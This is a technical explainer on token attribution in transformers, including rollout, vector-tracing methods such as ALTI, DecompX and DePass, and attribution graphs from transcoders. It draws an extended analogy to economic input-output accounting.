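Kostoska and colleagues describe the economy as an absorbing Markov chain, which makes the shared assumption precise. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. An absorbing chain has at least one state that the process can't leave. The process follows a dollar backwards from the industry that receives it. At each industry, the dollar either goes to a supplier, with a probability equal to the input coefficient, or stops as value added.

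In the two-sector economy, a dollar spent on food stops at the food processor with probability 0.3, goes to a farm with probability 0.3 and goes to another food processor with probability 0.4. The Leontief inverse gives the expected number of visits to each sector before the dollar stops, which is 0.667 for farming. The dollar stops at each farm visit with probability 0.7, so it becomes farm value added with probability 0.467, the same share as before. Kostoska and colleagues credit the economist Robert Solow with first connecting Markov chains to Leontief's model, in 1952.

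Rollout follows the same procedure. A walker starts at the last position's final state and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each step according to the probabilities in $A^2$ and then $A^1$. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walker ends at that token.

Both walkers forget where they came from. If the walker is now at node $j$ and was previously at node $k$, then

$$P(\text{next}=i \mid \text{now}=j,\ \text{before}=k) = P(\text{next}=i \mid \text{now}=j)$$

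The walker moves backwards, so $k$ is the buyer and $i$ is the supplier. The equation is therefore the proportionality assumption, because the mix of inputs doesn't depend on the buyer. In the two-sector economy, food processors sell flour to each other and animal feed to farms, and the model assigns the same 30 cents of farm goods to a dollar of flour as to a dollar of feed. Rollout assumes that every head that attends to a hidden state copies its tokens in the same proportions.

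In *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Measuring Carbon Footprints*, Loomis, Cooper and Crutchfield (2021) split the economic assumption into two parts, that all of a sector's buyers get the same product and that they all pay the same price. Rollout requires two corresponding assumptions, that heads copy the same mix and that a given attention weight always moves the same amount of content.

Loomis and colleagues also show that these assumptions can themselves create patterns. They traced carbon emissions through trade tables generated with random relations between countries, and the results still regularly showed lopsided flows between regions. When trade deficits were small and emissions per dollar differed widely, those differences largely determined the direction of the flows to and from the most extreme regions, and the trade tables had only a secondary effect.

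### How wrong can it be?

Cars made in Mexico are a good test because different buyers get cars with very different parts. In the conference talk *Reassessing Value-Added Cross-Border Supply Chains*, de Gortari gives the example of Ford, which assembles cars in Mexico from American parts for American buyers, and Volkswagen, which assembles cars there from other parts for German buyers. An input-output table has only one Mexican car industry, so it assigns both cars the same average mix of parts.

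De Gortari (2019), in *Disentangling Global Value Chains*, used Mexican customs records for 2014, which list each firm's imports and exports. The United States supplied 74 percent of the foreign inputs in Mexican vehicles sold to American consumers, but only 18 percent of those in vehicles sold to German consumers. These figures still depend on a weaker version of the same assumption, that each firm uses the same mix of inputs for everything it makes.

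The difference greatly affects estimates of value added. The conventional method puts the US share of the value in US imports of Mexican manufactures at 18 percent, while de Gortari, using the customs data, puts it at 30 percent. The higher figure is an estimate, because customs records don't cover purchases within Mexico. He assumed that exports use only imported inputs, then looked for the set of supply chains closest to that assumption that matched the input-output table.

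His range of possible answers depends less on such assumptions. If the mix can vary by buyer, the input-output table alone is consistent with a US share of about 3 to 52 percent. Adding the customs data narrows this to 5 to 35 percent. Both 18 and 30 percent are possible for manufactures as a whole, so the customs data don't refute the conventional total. For computers and electronics, however, the conventional estimate of 23 percent is above the range with customs data, which is 5 to 20 percent.

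The conventional method uses a first-order Markov chain, in which a supplier's share depends only on the current industry. De Gortari uses a second-order chain, in which the share also depends on who buys that industry's output. This is more realistic but requires far more information. His world table has 44 regions and 56 industries, or 2,464 combinations. The table supplies all of the roughly 6 million input shares that a first-order chain needs, but a second-order chain needs about 15 billion. Many different sets of supply chains are therefore consistent with the same table.

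Flaaen, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *An Anatomy of U.S. Establishments' Trade Linkages in Global Value Chains*, give a small example of how the error arises. Firm 1 buys inputs worth 100 dollars from Mexico, produces goods worth 500 dollars and exports 150 dollars' worth to the United Kingdom. Firm 2 buys inputs worth 100 dollars from China, produces goods worth 1,000 dollars and exports 300 dollars' worth to Germany. If a table combines the two firms into one industry, it gives the following results in dollars:

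| Imported inputs in exports | Actual | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| From Mexico to the United Kingdom | 30 | 10 |
| From Mexico to Germany | 0 | 20 |
| From China to the United Kingdom | 0 | 10 |
| From China to Germany | 30 | 20 |

The total is 60 dollars either way, so the total can't reveal the mistake.

The researchers then linked the imports and exports of American factories. Across manufacturing, the share of input costs from each country had a correlation of 0.64 with estimates from a standard world table. For pairs of countries, such as Mexican inputs in exports to France, the correlation was only 0.42. So proportional accounting has some value, but it does worse for particular routes. One of its typical errors, which Flaaen and colleagues call "excess smoothing", is to give every pair of countries a positive amount, even though in several sectors more than 10 percent of pairs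 had no link through any factory.

Smoothing can also hide a pattern almost completely. In the factory data, the flow of inputs into exports was about 3.7 times as large when the inputs came from the country that bought the exports, other things being equal. The same kind of analysis on the world table gave a difference of only about 8 percent.

### Two tokens in one hidden state

A hidden state can be analogous to the Mexican car industry. Suppose two tokens make equal, perpendicular contributions to a layer 1 state. Token $a$ supplies (½, 0) and token $b$ supplies (0, ½), so the state is (½, ½). In layer 2, a head attends to this state, but its value path keeps only the first number, so the head copies (½, 0).

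All of that came from $a$. If the attention weights stay the same, changing the amount of $b$ in the state doesn't affect what the head copies, and removing $a$ leaves it nothing to copy. The correct shares are therefore 100 and 0 percent, but rollout gives 50 and 50. If another head keeps only the second number, its correct shares are 0 and 100 percent, and rollout still gives 50 and 50. Rollout is right on average over the two heads, but wrong when the output depends on only one of them, just as the table of two firms had the right total but the wrong links.

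The attention weights don't show the problem, because with the same weights, a different value path could make $a$'s share anything from 0 to 100 percent. Rollout also adds excess smoothing of its own, since it gives every readable token a positive score even if the value paths discard everything the token supplied.

Real heads, like the one in the two-dimensional example, discard a lot. A hidden state in BERT-base has 768 numbers, and each head works with 64, so the head's value path ignores at least 704 of 768 perpendicular directions. A head can therefore read from and write to only a small subspace (a limited set of directions), as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) concludes that an earlier component can influence a later one only when the directions it writes to line up with those the later one reads.

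*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) works through a more complex case theoretically. After two attention steps, one hidden state is a sum of eight vectors, four for tokens and four for positions, each moved into its own subspace. A third head could then use any of these vectors separately, but rollout would give the same proportions whichever ones it used.

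It is less clear how often trained models keep tokens this separate. *Talking Heads* (2024) found cases where one head sent a signal to another through just one or two dimensions, and the researchers could control the signal by intervening on those dimensions. This is close to the example above, but they examined only one case of each type of communication and didn't find such a channel for the keys, the part of the query-key computation that represents the positions being read. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compared heads within a layer and found a pattern of reading from distinct subspaces, but describes the effects as very weak. Even if two heads read the same directions, rollout can be wrong for both, because those directions may contain mostly one token's contribution.

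Economists use the proportionality assumption because they lack better data. De Gortari notes that the problem would mostly disappear with tables of individual firms or products, but most countries don't record sales between firms. Researchers with access to a transformer's weights can record every hidden state, attention weight and value path for a given text, so they can calculate what each head copied from each contribution without assuming that it copied them all in proportion.

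## Can contributions be traced exactly as vectors instead of attention weights?

Contributions can be traced exactly as vectors in a transformer that has only attention layers, if we freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values they took on the given text. The output is then a linear function of the token embeddings, so it splits exactly into a sum of one vector per token. Real models also have MLPs. Several rules can divide an MLP's output among the tokens so that the contributions still sum to the full output, but different rules give the same token different scores.

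### An exact sum over paths

A hidden state affects the attention step in three ways. It helps determine the attention weights, sets the number that the normalisation divides by, and supplies the content that the value path copies. Only the third is linear, so freezing the first two leaves a linear computation. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, first to record the attention patterns and then to use those patterns regardless of the hidden states.

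The formula is shorter if we treat the residual connection as an extra head, number 0, in which every position attends only to itself with weight 1 and copies its vector unchanged. Let $\tilde a_{ij}^{l,h}$ be the attention weight divided by the frozen normalisation scale of position $j$, and let $W^{l,h}$ be the value-path matrix, including the normalisation's other fixed factors. Substituting each layer into the next gives

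$$x_i^{L} = \sum_{p_0,\dots,p_{L-1}}\ \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L} \tilde a_{p_l\,p_{l-1}}^{\,l,h_l}\Big)\; x_{p_0}^{0}\, W^{1,h_1} W^{2,h_2} \cdots W^{L,h_L}, \qquad p_L = i$$

Each term is one path, with a choice of head at every step. The path starts at the input token in position $p_0$ and is at position $p_l$ after layer $l$. The product in brackets is a single number, as in rollout. The matrices determine what remains of the token's embedding after all the copying. If the model has biases, extra terms start at a bias instead of a token.

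Rollout follows from this formula if the normalisation does nothing and every value-path matrix is the identity matrix divided by the number of heads. The three-token decoder shows what happens otherwise. Suppose it has one head per layer and no normalisation. Tokens 1 and 3 have the embedding (1, 0), and token 2 has (0, 1). The value path in layer 1 copies vectors unchanged, but the one in layer 2 keeps only the first number. Token 2 can reach the last position by four paths:

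| Step in layer 1 | Step in layer 2 | Product of weights | Vector that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connection at position 2 | Position 3 attends to position 2 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.70 | (0, 0) |
| Position 2 attends to itself | Position 3 attends to position 2 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | (0, 0) |
| Position 3 attends to position 2 | Residual connection at position 3 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | (0, 0.6) |
| Position 3 attends to position 2 | Position 3 attends to itself | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | (0, 0) |

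The weights of token 2's paths add up to 1.70. Rollout halves them once per layer, which gives token 2 a score of 0.425, the highest of the three tokens. But paths with a total weight of 1.10 add nothing to the final state. Token 1 contributes (0.86, 0), token 2 contributes (0, 0.60) and token 3 contributes (1.44, 0), which add up to the final state of (2.30, 0.60). Token 2's contribution is the shortest of the three vectors.

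### One component per token

Real models have too many paths to list individually. With 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, as in BERT-base, a five-token text has about 2.7 × 10²¹ paths to each final hidden state. Elhage and colleagues note that running the expanded formula directly would be very slow, and exponentially slower as layers are added.

To test whether long paths matter, Elhage and colleagues grouped the paths by the number of heads they pass through. They ran a two-layer attention-only model several times with frozen attention patterns, feeding saved head outputs back in to limit path length. Paths through two heads had only a small effect on how well this model predicted text, though the researchers suspect these paths matter more in larger models.

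Attribution needs only the total for each token, which is much easier to compute. Let $x_{i\leftarrow k}^{l}$ be the part of the hidden state at position $i$ that came from token $k$. At the start, each embedding belongs entirely to its own token, so $x_{i\leftarrow k}^{0}$ is $x_i^{0}$ if $i = k$ and zero otherwise. Every layer then treats each part as it treats the whole state:

$$x_{i\leftarrow k}^{l} = \sum_{h=0}^{H} \sum_{j} \tilde a_{ij}^{\,l,h}\; x_{j\leftarrow k}^{l-1}\, W^{l,h}$$

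This gives the same totals as the list of paths because all paths that meet at a position have the same possible continuations. Adding them there and then continuing gives the same result as continuing each one and adding at the end. In the example, token 2's component after layer 1 is (0, 1.4) at position 2 and (0, 0.6) at position 3. The layer 2 head combines these into 0.7 × (0, 1.4) + 0.2 × (0, 0.6) = (0, 1.1), which the value path turns into zero. The residual connection keeps the (0, 0.6). This method requires storing and updating one vector per token at every position instead of a single vector.

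Tracing vectors this way removes the proportionality assumption. In the earlier example of two tokens that share a hidden state, if a head keeps only the first number, the trace now attributes the copied content to token $a$ alone.

Multiplying each final component by the output weights for a chosen word gives one number per token. The numbers can be negative, and they add up to the word's logit. Because the frozen model is linear, removal, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give these same numbers if an absent token is represented by a vector of zeros. They apply only to the frozen model, since deleting a token from the real one would also change the attention weights. The sum also leaves out the MLPs, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues.

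### Vectors within a layer

Researchers first used vectors to improve the scores within single layers. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring token $j$'s contribution to position $i$ by the length of the vector that the heads move, $\sum_h a_{ij}^{h} x_j W_{OV}^{h}$, instead of by the attention weight. This measure includes the value path, so a token with a large attention weight can still have a small contribution. This matters because heads often attend to some default token when they find nothing relevant, as Elhage and colleagues observed, and the value vector there is small. A year later, Kobayashi and colleagues extended the measure to include the residual connection and the normalisation after it.

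Modarressi and colleagues' GlobEnc (2022) extends this to the whole encoder layer, except for the direct effect of the MLP. It adds the second residual connection and the second normalisation, then multiplies the layers together as rollout does. The table shows how closely the scores' token rankings matched those from gradient times input, for the same three BERT-base models they used to test rollout's fixed residual weight.

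| Parts included in the vector lengths | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and value path | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Plus the first residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Plus the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Plus the second residual connection and normalisation | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The method in the third row includes more of the model than the one in the second but scores far worse. Modarressi and colleagues conclude that the two normalisations help only when both are included, presumably because the second normalisation partly undoes the first's rescaling. A more complete account of a layer can therefore give worse scores, which would be hard to know without a test.

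ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues also introduced in 2022, covers the attention block but changes how a vector becomes a score. Ferrando and colleagues had two objections to length. The vectors that make up a sum can point in very different directions, and a few coordinates with unusually large values can dominate the length. ALTI instead gives a higher score to a vector the closer it lies to the sum. If $z_1, \dots, z_m$ add up to $y$, the score of $z_j$ is

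$$\frac{\max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z_k\|_1)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Again, rollout combines the layers.

Ferrando and colleagues removed up to half of the tokens in film reviews, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the average fall in the probability BERT gave its original answer. The fall was 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for GlobEnc, 0.223 for the best gradient method and 0.317 for ALTI. When they changed only the scoring rule, from length to a version of the distance rule, the fall rose from 0.134 to 0.300. However, the length-based version in that comparison included only the first normalisation, the combination that did badly in the table above. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference.

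ALTI and GlobEnc use vectors only within each layer. Before moving to the next layer, they reduce every vector to one number, and multiplying these numbers brings back the proportionality assumption.

### Vectors through every layer

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) carries one vector per token through all the layers of an encoder, including the MLPs and the final classifier, instead of using rollout. To get through an MLP, it replaces the nonlinear function $g$ at each neuron (one of the MLP's internal units) with a straight line through the origin. If the neuron's total input is $z$, the line has slope $g(z)/z$. This line gives the right output at $z$, and because it is linear, each token's part of the input can pass through it separately.

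Biases don't belong to any token, so DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of the bias's dot product with each token's component. This makes the tokens' scores add up to the classifier's score for a class.

Modarressi and colleagues masked increasing proportions of the top-ranked tokens and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. These are the results for BERT-base:

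| | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the model's accuracy fell only from 92.9 to 90.3 percent when all but the 10 percent of tokens that DecompX ranked highest were removed.

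Part of this lead comes from the final classifier. DecompX includes it and so shows whether a token supports or opposes the predicted class, while GlobEnc and ALTI stop at the last hidden state. Leaving out the classifier hurt DecompX more than leaving out the MLPs or the biases. Carrying vectors also helps by itself, since DecompX did better than GlobEnc even without all three. All of these tests used encoders that classify English text, and Modarressi and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test larger models such as GPT-2.

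Finding which routes matter in a large decoder doesn't require a full division among tokens. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) start at the final hidden state and work down. At each node, they score the incoming vectors with ALTI's distance rule, keep those above a threshold, such as 0.04, and repeat the process at the nodes those vectors came from. An MLP's output counts as one undivided link at its position, so the graph shows that an MLP mattered but not which tokens influenced it. Because the search starts from the hidden state and not from a logit, the routes are the same whichever next word the user asks about.

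The main gain is speed. The usual way to find important components is patching, which replaces an internal vector with the one from a contrasting prompt and measures the effect on the output. On 50 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a patching method took 8 minutes, while Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds. Ferrando and Voita's method found most of the attention heads already identified by patching, plus some that were active in every sentence. The additional heads disappeared when they subtracted the results for contrasting prompts that named three different people.

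Ferrando and Voita also showed how much the choice of contrast prompt matters. In a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, earlier work used a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast. They found that the same heads were important for the 01 prompt, because choosing a year later than 01 still requires a comparison. Those heads became less important when the starting year ended in 00. This is the familiar problem of choosing a baseline. They present it as a weakness of patching, but their own method also has it when they subtract one prompt's results from another's.

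### DePass, step by step

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply the same idea as DecompX to decoders with up to 70 billion parameters. For attribution to input tokens, their method works as follows:

1. It assigns each embedding to its own token, so every other token's component at that position is zero.
2. At each normalisation, it divides all the components at a position by the same number, which it computes from the complete hidden state.
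3. In each attention layer, it sends every component through the value paths with the recorded attention weights and adds the result to the component's old value.
4. In each MLP, it keeps every neuron's output as it was and divides that output among the tokens.
5. At the end, it multiplies each token's component by the output weights for a chosen word, which gives scores that add up to the word's logit.

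Step 4 is the main difference from DecompX. Neuron $r$ responds to a direction $f_r$ in the hidden state. The share of its output that goes to token $k$ at position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,k,r} = \frac{\exp\left(f_r \cdot x_{i\leftarrow k}\right)}{\sum_{k'} \exp\left(f_r \cdot x_{i\leftarrow k'}\right)}$$

This is a softmax over the tokens, so a token gets a larger share of the output if its component points more strongly in the neuron's direction. The shares are always positive and add up to 1.

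As written, the formula gives a share even to a token whose component is zero, because the exponential of zero is 1. In a decoder, the state above the first "the" in "the key to the cabinets" can't depend on the four later tokens. But if a neuron's dot product with the first token's component is 2, the formula gives that token only about 65 percent of the neuron's output and each later token about 9 percent. An implementation could avoid this by leaving out tokens that the position can't attend to.

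For the prompt "The capital of France is", the scores for the answer "Paris" were 8.94 for "capital", 5.06 for "France" and at most 1.20 for any other token. Rollout gave every word 0.13 and the start-of-text marker 0.35. The higher score for "capital" measures its contribution to the whole logit of "Paris", not to the model's preference for "Paris" over another word. For "known", another possible next word, "capital" scored 6.00 and "France" 1.80. Subtracting these from the scores for "Paris" leaves 2.94 for "capital" and 3.26 for "France", so "France" contributed most to the preference for "Paris" over "known".

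Hong and colleagues masked the top-ranked tokens in factual prompts and in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In Llama-2-13b, this lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking the tokens chosen by rollout, other attention scores or three gradient methods. When they kept only the top-ranked tokens, all methods performed about equally well, though the attention-based ones were slightly better. They didn't include ALTI or DecompX in these comparisons.

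They also tested whether it matters to trace a hidden state back to its tokens. They gave models a false statement followed by a question about the same fact. A linear classifier trained to recognise untruthful content in hidden states flagged suspicious positions. TACS, an earlier method, masks the tokens at those positions. Hong and colleagues instead used DePass to find which input tokens had contributed most to the untruthful signal, and masked the same number of tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts.

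| | No added statement | False statement | TACS masking | DePass masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39.4 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 |

DePass masking did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The two exceptions were both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The result suggests that models often represent a falsehood at a different position from the token that introduced it, a difference that token attribution should capture.

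### Turning vectors into scores

Even an exact set of vectors doesn't determine a set of scores. Suppose that three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1) to a hidden state. The sum is (1, 1), since most of the first contribution cancels against the second. The shares depend on the scoring rule:

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector | 50% | 33% | 17% |
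| ALTI's distance to the sum | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Projection on the sum | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Effect on a logit equal to the first number | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Scoring by length gives tokens 1 and 2 a combined share of 83 percent, although their vectors add up to (1, 0), which is no longer than token 3's vector. ALTI gives both a score of zero, because each vector is farther from the sum, (1, 1), than the zero vector is. Projection measures how far each vector extends in the direction of the sum, so it gives token 2 a negative score because that token's vector points partly in the opposite direction.

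Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, use projection to score the vectors that an attention layer adds up. If $o_i$ is the layer's attention output at position $i$, and $v_j$ is the vector that a head's value path produces from position $j$, then the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij} v_j)}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij}\, \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\, \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

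The three factors in each contribution weight are the attention weight, the relative length of the vector and the vector's alignment with the output. The contribution weights sum to 1 over all heads and positions.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 70.8 percent of the attention on average but had a contribution weight of only 0.142. (The paper's table gives identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, so one row may be a mistake.) The first token's value vector also tended to point away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so cancellation happens in trained models too. This cancellation seems useful, because shrinking the first token's value vector made the model's predictions worse. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the vector cancels the accumulated effect of many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens.

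Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the scores by setting value vectors to zero in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing the vectors with the highest contribution weights damaged predictions more than removing those with the highest attention weights, with or without an adjustment for length. Removing the lowest-ranked vectors did less damage. They left out the first token and others like it, and ranked the vectors by absolute value, so a vector that strongly opposed the output counted as important. They didn't include ALTI's distance rule in the comparison, though they criticise it for failing to distinguish vectors that reinforce the output from those that oppose it.

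Projection measures each contribution along the direction of the current sum, but later heads may use only some directions of a hidden state. In the table, token 3 gets a projection score of 0.5 but has no effect on a logit that depends only on the first number. Methods that carry vectors to the end, such as DePass, need a score only for the final output, where the chosen logit supplies the direction.

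### Several exact ways to divide an MLP's output

The MLP creates a harder problem, because here even the vectors aren't unique. Take a neuron that uses ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Token $a$ contributes 3 to its input and token $b$ contributes −2, so both the total input and the output are 1. All of these rules divide the output exactly:

| Rule | Token *a* | Token *b* |
|---|---|---|
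| Straight line through the origin (DecompX) | 3 | −2 |
| Softmax (DePass) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Subtract the smallest input, then rescale | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3 | −2 |

The neuron then multiplies its output by a fixed vector and adds the result to the hidden state. Different rules therefore produce different components for $a$ and $b$, and later layers carry the difference forward. The components add up to the true hidden state under every rule, so checking the sum can't show which rule is right.

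The rules also differ when a token switches a neuron off. If $b$ contributes −4 instead of −2, the total input is −1 and the output is 0. The straight-line and softmax rules then give both tokens zero, while Shapley values give 1.5 to $a$ and −1.5 to $b$, because $b$ prevented an output that $a$ alone would have caused.

The split from integrated gradients would also change with the baseline. *LIG* applies integrated gradients separately to the attention step and the MLP in BERT-base, combines the results and compares them with integrated gradients for the whole layer. In the attention step, it lets the attention weights change along the integration path instead of freezing them. Across 1,700 sentences, the choice between two MLP baselines hardly affected the agreement, while the attention baseline affected it much more. This comparison checks whether the method is consistent with itself,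 so it gives no reason to prefer integrated gradients to another rule.

Modarressi and colleagues say that they chose the straight line for completeness and efficiency, and that giving different tokens different slopes might be more accurate. Hong and colleagues compared three rules on Llama-2-7b by masking the 10 percent of tokens that each rule ranked highest in factual prompts. The probability of the right answer fell by 80.8 percent with softmax, 64.8 percent with the rule that subtracts the smallest input and 59.4 percent with a linear rule like the one in DecompX. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that softmax is a heuristic. Their test depends only on how the tokens are ranked, so it supports using softmax to rank them but doesn't show whether a token's share of a neuron's output should be 0.01 or −2.

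Another disadvantage of the softmax rule is that a word's score can depend on whether its tokens are treated separately or as one unit. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the model splits the surname into three tokens, whose DePass scores add up to 6.05. When Hong and colleagues treated the surname as one unit from the start, its score was 4.12. The total for the whole prompt stayed at about 22.2, so the difference went to the other words. With the straight-line rule, grouping tokens would change only how the biases are shared, because the group's component would pass through the same linear map as its parts.

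## How do attribution graphs trace paths through the MLP layers?

Attribution graphs trace paths through the MLP layers by replacing the MLPs with trained approximations made of more interpretable units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). For a given text, the input to each unit is a sum of contributions from tokens and earlier units, so it divides among them in only one way. Direct links between units therefore don't require a choice between rules such as DecompX's straight line and DePass's softmax. But the paths depend on the approximation, and the original model may work differently.

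### Replacing the MLPs with sparse features

A transcoder is a network that learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its internal units, called features, far outnumber the MLP's, but only a few are active at any position. This is meant to make features easier to interpret than ordinary neurons, which often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

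Each feature has an encoder vector, which is the direction in the hidden state that it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. In a per-layer transcoder, a feature contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, m^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

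Here the column vector $m^{\ell}$ is the hidden state that enters the MLP of layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training penalises both the approximation error and the amount of feature activity.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

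Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50 percent of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80 percent confident, so there were few easy cases. Errors also build up, because each layer's features receive a hidden state that earlier errors have changed.

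### Error nodes and linear edges

Because a replacement that matches the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation, and add it back as a constant called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. The hidden states and logits then match the original model's exactly.

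This match isn't evidence that the transcoders are accurate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture, so even useless transcoders would produce a match, with larger error nodes.

The attribution graph for a prompt has nodes for the token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. The same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

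$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J^{\ell \to \ell_t}\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector that it adds at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. $J^{\ell \to \ell_t}$ is the linear map that carries a vector from the position of $s$ to the position of $t$. It sums over all routes through frozen attention and residual connections, as in the exact decomposition of an attention-only model. MLPs play no part in $J$ because their outputs have nodes of their own. If $s$ has an activation of 2, and one unit of it arrives with a dot product of 1.5 with $e_t$, the edge is 3.

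The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The formula in *Circuit Tracing* omits the factor $a_s$ from this sum, presumably by mistake. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the correct version.

Ameisen and colleagues call attribution "well-defined" here because these direct interactions are linear, as in 2*a* + 3*b*, where all the scoring rules agreed. This holds only for a chosen transcoder, with attention frozen, and for direct effects on a pre-activation. The threshold makes the activation nonlinear, so dividing credit over two or more edges again requires a rule.

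The graph also leaves out inactive features, even though a token may matter because it keeps a feature inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features, which helps explain why the model answers at all. When the model completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that an earlier "Sally" contributed, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token.

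### Pruning as input-output accounting

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones worth looking at, Ameisen and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Replace every edge with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and store them in a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source.
3. Compute $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$.
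4. Average the rows of $B$ that belong to output tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This gives every node an influence score.
5. Keep the highest-scoring nodes that together have about 80 percent of the total influence.
6. Recompute the influence of these nodes, multiply each remaining edge by the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98 percent of the total.

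Suppose that a graph for the output "is" has two tokens, one error node and one feature, with these edges:

| | From "key" | From "cabinets" | From the error node | From the feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the feature | 3 | −1 | 0 | | 2 |
| To the output "is" | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each matrix has five rows and five columns, one for each node. The table gives the rows for the feature and the output, which come last. The rows for the two tokens and the error node contain only zeros.

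| Row | "Key" | "Cabinets" | Error node | Feature | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, feature | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A$, output | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $B$, feature | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$, output | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row of $B$ contains the influence scores if the output has a weight of 1. "Key" influences the output only through the feature, so its score is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The score for "Cabinets" is also 0.375, with 0.25 from its direct path and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 through the feature.

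Like rollout, this is value-added accounting. $B$ is the Leontief inverse without its first term, and the output probabilities act as final demand. Embeddings and error nodes are primary inputs because nothing flows into them, and features only pass on what they receive. The shares of the primary inputs therefore add up to 1 (0.375 + 0.375 + 0.25). Ameisen and colleagues call the tokens' part of this total, here 0.75, the replacement score. The remaining 0.25 comes from the error nodes, which are like imports of unrecorded origin.

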